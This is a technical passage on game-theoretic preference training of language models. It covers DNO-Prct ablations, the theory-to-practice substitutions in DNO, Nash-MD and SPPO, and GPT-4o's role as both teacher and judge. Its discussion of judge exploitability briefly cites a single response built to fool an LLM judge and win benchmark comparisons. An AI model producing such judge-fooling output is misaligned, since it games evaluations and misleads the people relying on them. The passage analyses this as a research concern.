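The convergence theorems assume exact updates, but the language-model experiments use substitutes that take less compute. The difference is easiest to see in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), because Rosset and colleagues published both a theoretical version and a practical one, DNO-Prct. In their largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DNO-Prct reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo. Tsai and colleagues have since reimplemented the method from its published description, applied it to two other models and tested the effect of removing parts of it.

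### How DNO-Prct works

The model in training is the "student", and GPT-4o is the "teacher". Tsai and colleagues divide about 64,000 prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback into three parts and use one part per round. Each round has five steps:

1. The student writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The teacher rates these five and its own answer side by side, giving each a score from 0 to 6 for qualities such as relevance, correctness and concision.
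3. A script pairs each response that scored at least 5 with every response that scored at least two points lower. One point is enough if the student's response beats the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.
4. The script adds old pairs without rating them again, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before.
5. The student trains on all the pairs once with the DPO loss, using its own weights from the start of the round as the reference policy.

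A full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o also the judge. Brackets show the average response length in characters.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% (2,237) | 6.8% (1,375) |
| 1 | 39.0% (3,281) | 9.9% (2,424) |
| 2 | 41.6% (3,626) | 13.6% (5,365) |
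| 3 | 45.3% (3,786) | 18.4% (7,506) |

The trained 8B model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% in the same test. Without length control, the 8B model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. The Mistral model's responses became more than five times as long, and Tsai and colleagues didn't check whether the length adjustment is reliable at that length.

### Which parts matter

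A second set of runs used Llama 3.1 8B and left out or changed one part at a time.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer scored higher | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
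| No replay of old pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The run without replay started from a different checkpoint. A run from that checkpoint with replay scored 44.9%, so replay raised the score by 9.9 points. The other changes lowered the score by between 5.9 and 8.7 points.

These drops appear mainly after the length adjustment. Three of the four variants have raw win rates within a point of the full method's. The ranking of the method's parts therefore depends on the adjustment, which may not work well for responses as long as these, and the full method's were the longest.

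Differences between implementations can be just as large. A separate version of the pipeline, with the same rating margin but a limit on training steps, scored only 37.7%. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the variation between identical runs is unknown.

The number of responses sampled per prompt made little difference. The length-controlled win rate was 44.9% with one response, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. In the separate pipeline, the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% as the minimum rating margin was raised from one point to five.

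### The guarantees DNO-Prct gives up

In the theory, a response's reward is its win rate against the student's current responses, so the reward changes as the student changes. DNO-Prct replaces the win rate with a rubric score. In a preference cycle, the response with the highest win rate depends on the student's current responses, which is how self-play can respond to the cycle. A fixed rubric would rank the same response first in every round. The student would then be maximising an ordinary reward, and the proof that self-play approaches the equilibrium of the judges' preferences would no longer apply.

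GPT-4o's scores aren't completely fixed. Over the three Llama rounds, its average score for the teacher's answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26, although GPT-4o had written those answers in advance. It may have scored them lower because they appeared next to better student responses, or the later prompts may have been harder.

The loss function changes the size of each update. Suppose two responses have win rates of 90% and 30% against the current policy. The theoretical loss trains the policy to predict the better one with probability σ(0.6), or 65%. With the loss coefficient of 0.1 that Tsai and colleagues use (a step size of η = 10), the log-odds of the pair rise by 6 and stop. The DPO loss instead sets the target at 100%. Even a prediction of 99% would require the log-odds to rise by 46, and raising them further would still lower the loss. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate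 and the number of training steps, not on η. DNO's theorem about one learned step bounds the distance from the exact update, so it doesn't apply to the DPO loss, which has a different target. The guarantee that each policy beats the one before it also holds only for updates close to the exact one.

Rosset and colleagues justify the DPO loss by rescaling. Multiplying both the win rates and the loss coefficient by ten leaves the exact update unchanged but raises the target for this pair to 99.8%. A larger coefficient worsens their error bound, so they keep only pairs with a large margin and hope to need less rescaling. Tsai and colleagues point out that a two-point gap on a rubric doesn't correspond to any known gap in win rate. Testing the argument would require training with several coefficients, which they didn't do.

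The margin filter could also hinder training near an equilibrium that mixes responses. At equilibrium, every response in the mixture wins half its comparisons against the policy, so the gaps in win rate between these responses shrink towards zero as the policy gets close. The filter would then discard nearly every pair of them, leaving the student almost no signal for correcting the mixture.

Adding the teacher's answer changes the opponent. Suppose the scores really were win rates against the other five responses, four from the student and one from the teacher. Suppose also that the student always gives response a, which always beats the teacher's answer, and that response b beats a 70% of the time but always loses to the teacher's answer. Then a scores 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.60, while b scores 4/5 × 0.7 = 0.56. The student would keep giving a, although b's win rate against a is 0.2 above even.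 This example needs a preference cycle, the case game-based methods are meant to handle.

Replaying pairs from earlier rounds also conflicts with the theory, where the target for every pair depends on the current policy. A replayed pair keeps its old label, and because the reference policy resets each round, training on the pair again pushes the student further in the same direction. Removing replay nevertheless lowered the score, so this departure may have improved training.

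Tsai and colleagues list noisy ratings as another source of error. GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were responses, and the script skipped those prompts. The teacher's answer always came last in the list, so any bias towards a position would consistently help or hurt the teacher. They also note that the student's responses go out of date during each round of training. This matters less for the theory, which also fixes the opponent at the start of each round. However, five responses cover only a small part of what the student could say.

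DNO's convergence result covers the mixture of the policies from all rounds. Rosset and colleagues output the single policy that does best on validation data, and Tsai and colleagues report the policy after each round. Neither group tested the mixture.

### Substitutions in Nash-MD and SPPO

Nash-MD's theorem uses a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference policy, defined over whole responses. Sampling from it exactly is impractical, so the language-model version mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which can give noticeably different results. Suppose both models begin a reply with "Yes" or "No" equally often and agree on everything after "No". After "Yes", the policy gives one sentence 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the reference policy does the reverse. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses begins with "Yes" 37.5% of the time, because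 replies on which the models disagree get less weight. The token-level mixture begins with "Yes" 50% of the time, because later disagreements don't affect the first token's probabilities. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced Nash-MD, leaves the analysis of this difference for future work.

The trained version of Nash-MD also takes one gradient step against each opponent instead of computing the exact update. It penalises moving away from the reference policy rather than from the mixture. For the true geometric mixture, the two penalties have the same gradient at the current policy, up to a constant factor, so the replacement is exact for a single step. The theorem, however, requires many steps against each opponent. It also requires the reference policy's weight in the mixture to shrink as 2/(t + 2), which is 0.125 at update 14 and 0.0002 at update 10,000. The best model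 in the summarisation experiment kept the weight at 0.125 for all 10,000 steps.

In training, SPPO replaces the normalising term log Zₜ with η/2, because estimating the term takes extra samples and comparisons. Wu and colleagues show that this value is correct in the limit of many samples if every comparison between two responses is certain to go one way, with each direction equally likely. But under that assumption, every response wins half its comparisons on average, so the exact update wouldn't change the policy.

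When some responses are better than others, log Zₜ is larger than η/2, and the probabilities SPPO targets add up to more than one. No policy can match them all, so the regression can only fit them approximately. Suppose response a always beats response b and the current policy gives each half the time. With η = 1, the exact update raises the probability of a to 62.2%, and the best fit to SPPO's targets raises it to 61.9%. With η = 10, the figures are 99.3% and 96.2%. Replacing log Zₜ with η/2 therefore makes little difference when steps are small but matters when they are large.

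The constant may also help in practice. DPO, INPO and DNO avoid log Zₜ by training on the difference between two responses. With few pairs per prompt, that difference can grow while both responses become less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data. SPPO gives the winner and the loser separate targets, so it explicitly trains the model to make the winner more likely. Wu and colleagues cite Pal and coauthors' 2024 finding that DPO can lower the loser's probability while hardly changing the winner's.

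The table sets out the main substitutions, including several from other methods.

| Method | Step in the proof | Step in the trained version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Reward is the win rate against the current policy | Rubric score, with the teacher's answer in the list | The target may not be the equilibrium |
| DNO | Targets between 27% and 73% | DPO loss with a target of 100% | No bound on the distance from the exact update |
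| DNO | Output is the mixture of all rounds | A single policy | No average-iterate guarantee |
| Nash-MD | Geometric mixture of whole responses | Mixture at each token | The opponent differs from the one in the proof |
| Nash-MD | Exact update with a shrinking mixture weight | One gradient step with a fixed weight | No guarantee of reaching the regularised equilibrium |
| SPPO | Exact log Zₜ | Constant η/2 | An error that grows with the step size |
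| Nash-EMA | Mixture of past policies | Average of past weights | The averaged network may be a different policy |
| Nash Prox | Target policy stays fixed during each inner loop | Target policy moves after every update | The proved rate doesn't apply |
| INPO and ONPO | Exact minimum of the loss in each round | A limited number of gradient steps | Convergence can fail, as it did for ONPO in small games |

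### GPT-4o as teacher and judge

In the main experiments of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's responses and judged the final comparisons. Its own answers were the winners in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. The student could therefore have raised its score partly by learning to write like GPT-4o.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) documents this problem in experiments where LLM judges favoured student models trained on data from a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller students, and the paper describes it as hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. Tsai and colleagues report that the average leakage score in that study was about 24% when one model both generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. These figures come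 from other experiments, so subtracting them from the DNO-Prct results wouldn't give a corrected win rate.

Runs with other annotators partly test whether the gains depend on GPT-4o's ratings. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses instead of GPT-4o, the Llama student gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6. With Mistral Large as the annotator, the Mistral student gained 9.5 points instead of 11.7. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on them. But GPT-4o was still the judge, and Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. The smaller gains could also mean that GPT-4o rates more accurately.

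The equilibrium can be a bad target if the judge can be fooled. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zheng and coauthors in which giving the same response to every prompt, one designed to fool the judge, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Under the judge's preferences, the benchmark's reference responses therefore have an exploitability of at least 0.365. An equilibrium policy would have to win at least half the time against the fooling response, and it might do so by giving similar responses, so solving the game more accurately could produce a less useful model.

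### Game-solving, fresh data or a strong teacher

DNO-Prct is a form of iterative DPO with particular rules for choosing pairs, as both groups acknowledge, so its gains don't show that solving a game helps. The clearest evidence is the run with one student response per prompt. Its pairs compared student responses only with teacher answers, never with each other, yet it reached 44.9%, slightly more than the run with five responses.

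The teacher's answers account for a large part of the gain. In the second set of runs, the full method improved on the starting model by 12.2 points, and the version without teacher answers improved on it by 5.3. Imitation alone might explain this difference, since Sharma and coauthors found in 2024 that training directly on GPT-4's answers outperformed the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. Tsai and colleagues didn't train a model to imitate GPT-4o's answers, but Rosset and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4 Turbo's. Imitation raised their model's length-controlled win rate only from 10.8% to 11.6%, while three rounds of DNO-Prct raised it to 22.6%. In that experiment, the model learned much more from comparisons between good and bad responses than from good responses alone.

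Fresh responses from the student also seem to help. One round of DNO-Prct scored two points higher than three passes of ordinary DPO over UltraFeedback's existing responses, but many of those responses came from weaker, older models. In a closer comparison, Rosset and colleagues shuffled together the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them in one pass. Its length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, four points lower than with separate rounds. But it scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with 7.70 out of 10 instead of 7.48, so the advantage of separate rounds depends on the test.

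Tsai and colleagues cite two other papers that support the importance of fresh data, and neither paper's explanation requires a preference game. Tang, Guo and coauthors (2024, not the group behind RSPO) concluded that online methods outperformed offline ones mainly because they trained on the current model's own responses. Lanchantin and coauthors (2025) found that refreshing the responses only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing continuously.

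SPPO and INPO improved their starting models without teacher answers, so a strong teacher isn't necessary. INPO also beat iterative DPO when both used the same reward model as judge, which suggests that the loss matters as well as the data, even without cyclic preferences. Tsai and colleagues didn't test whether DNO-Prct can handle cyclic preferences.
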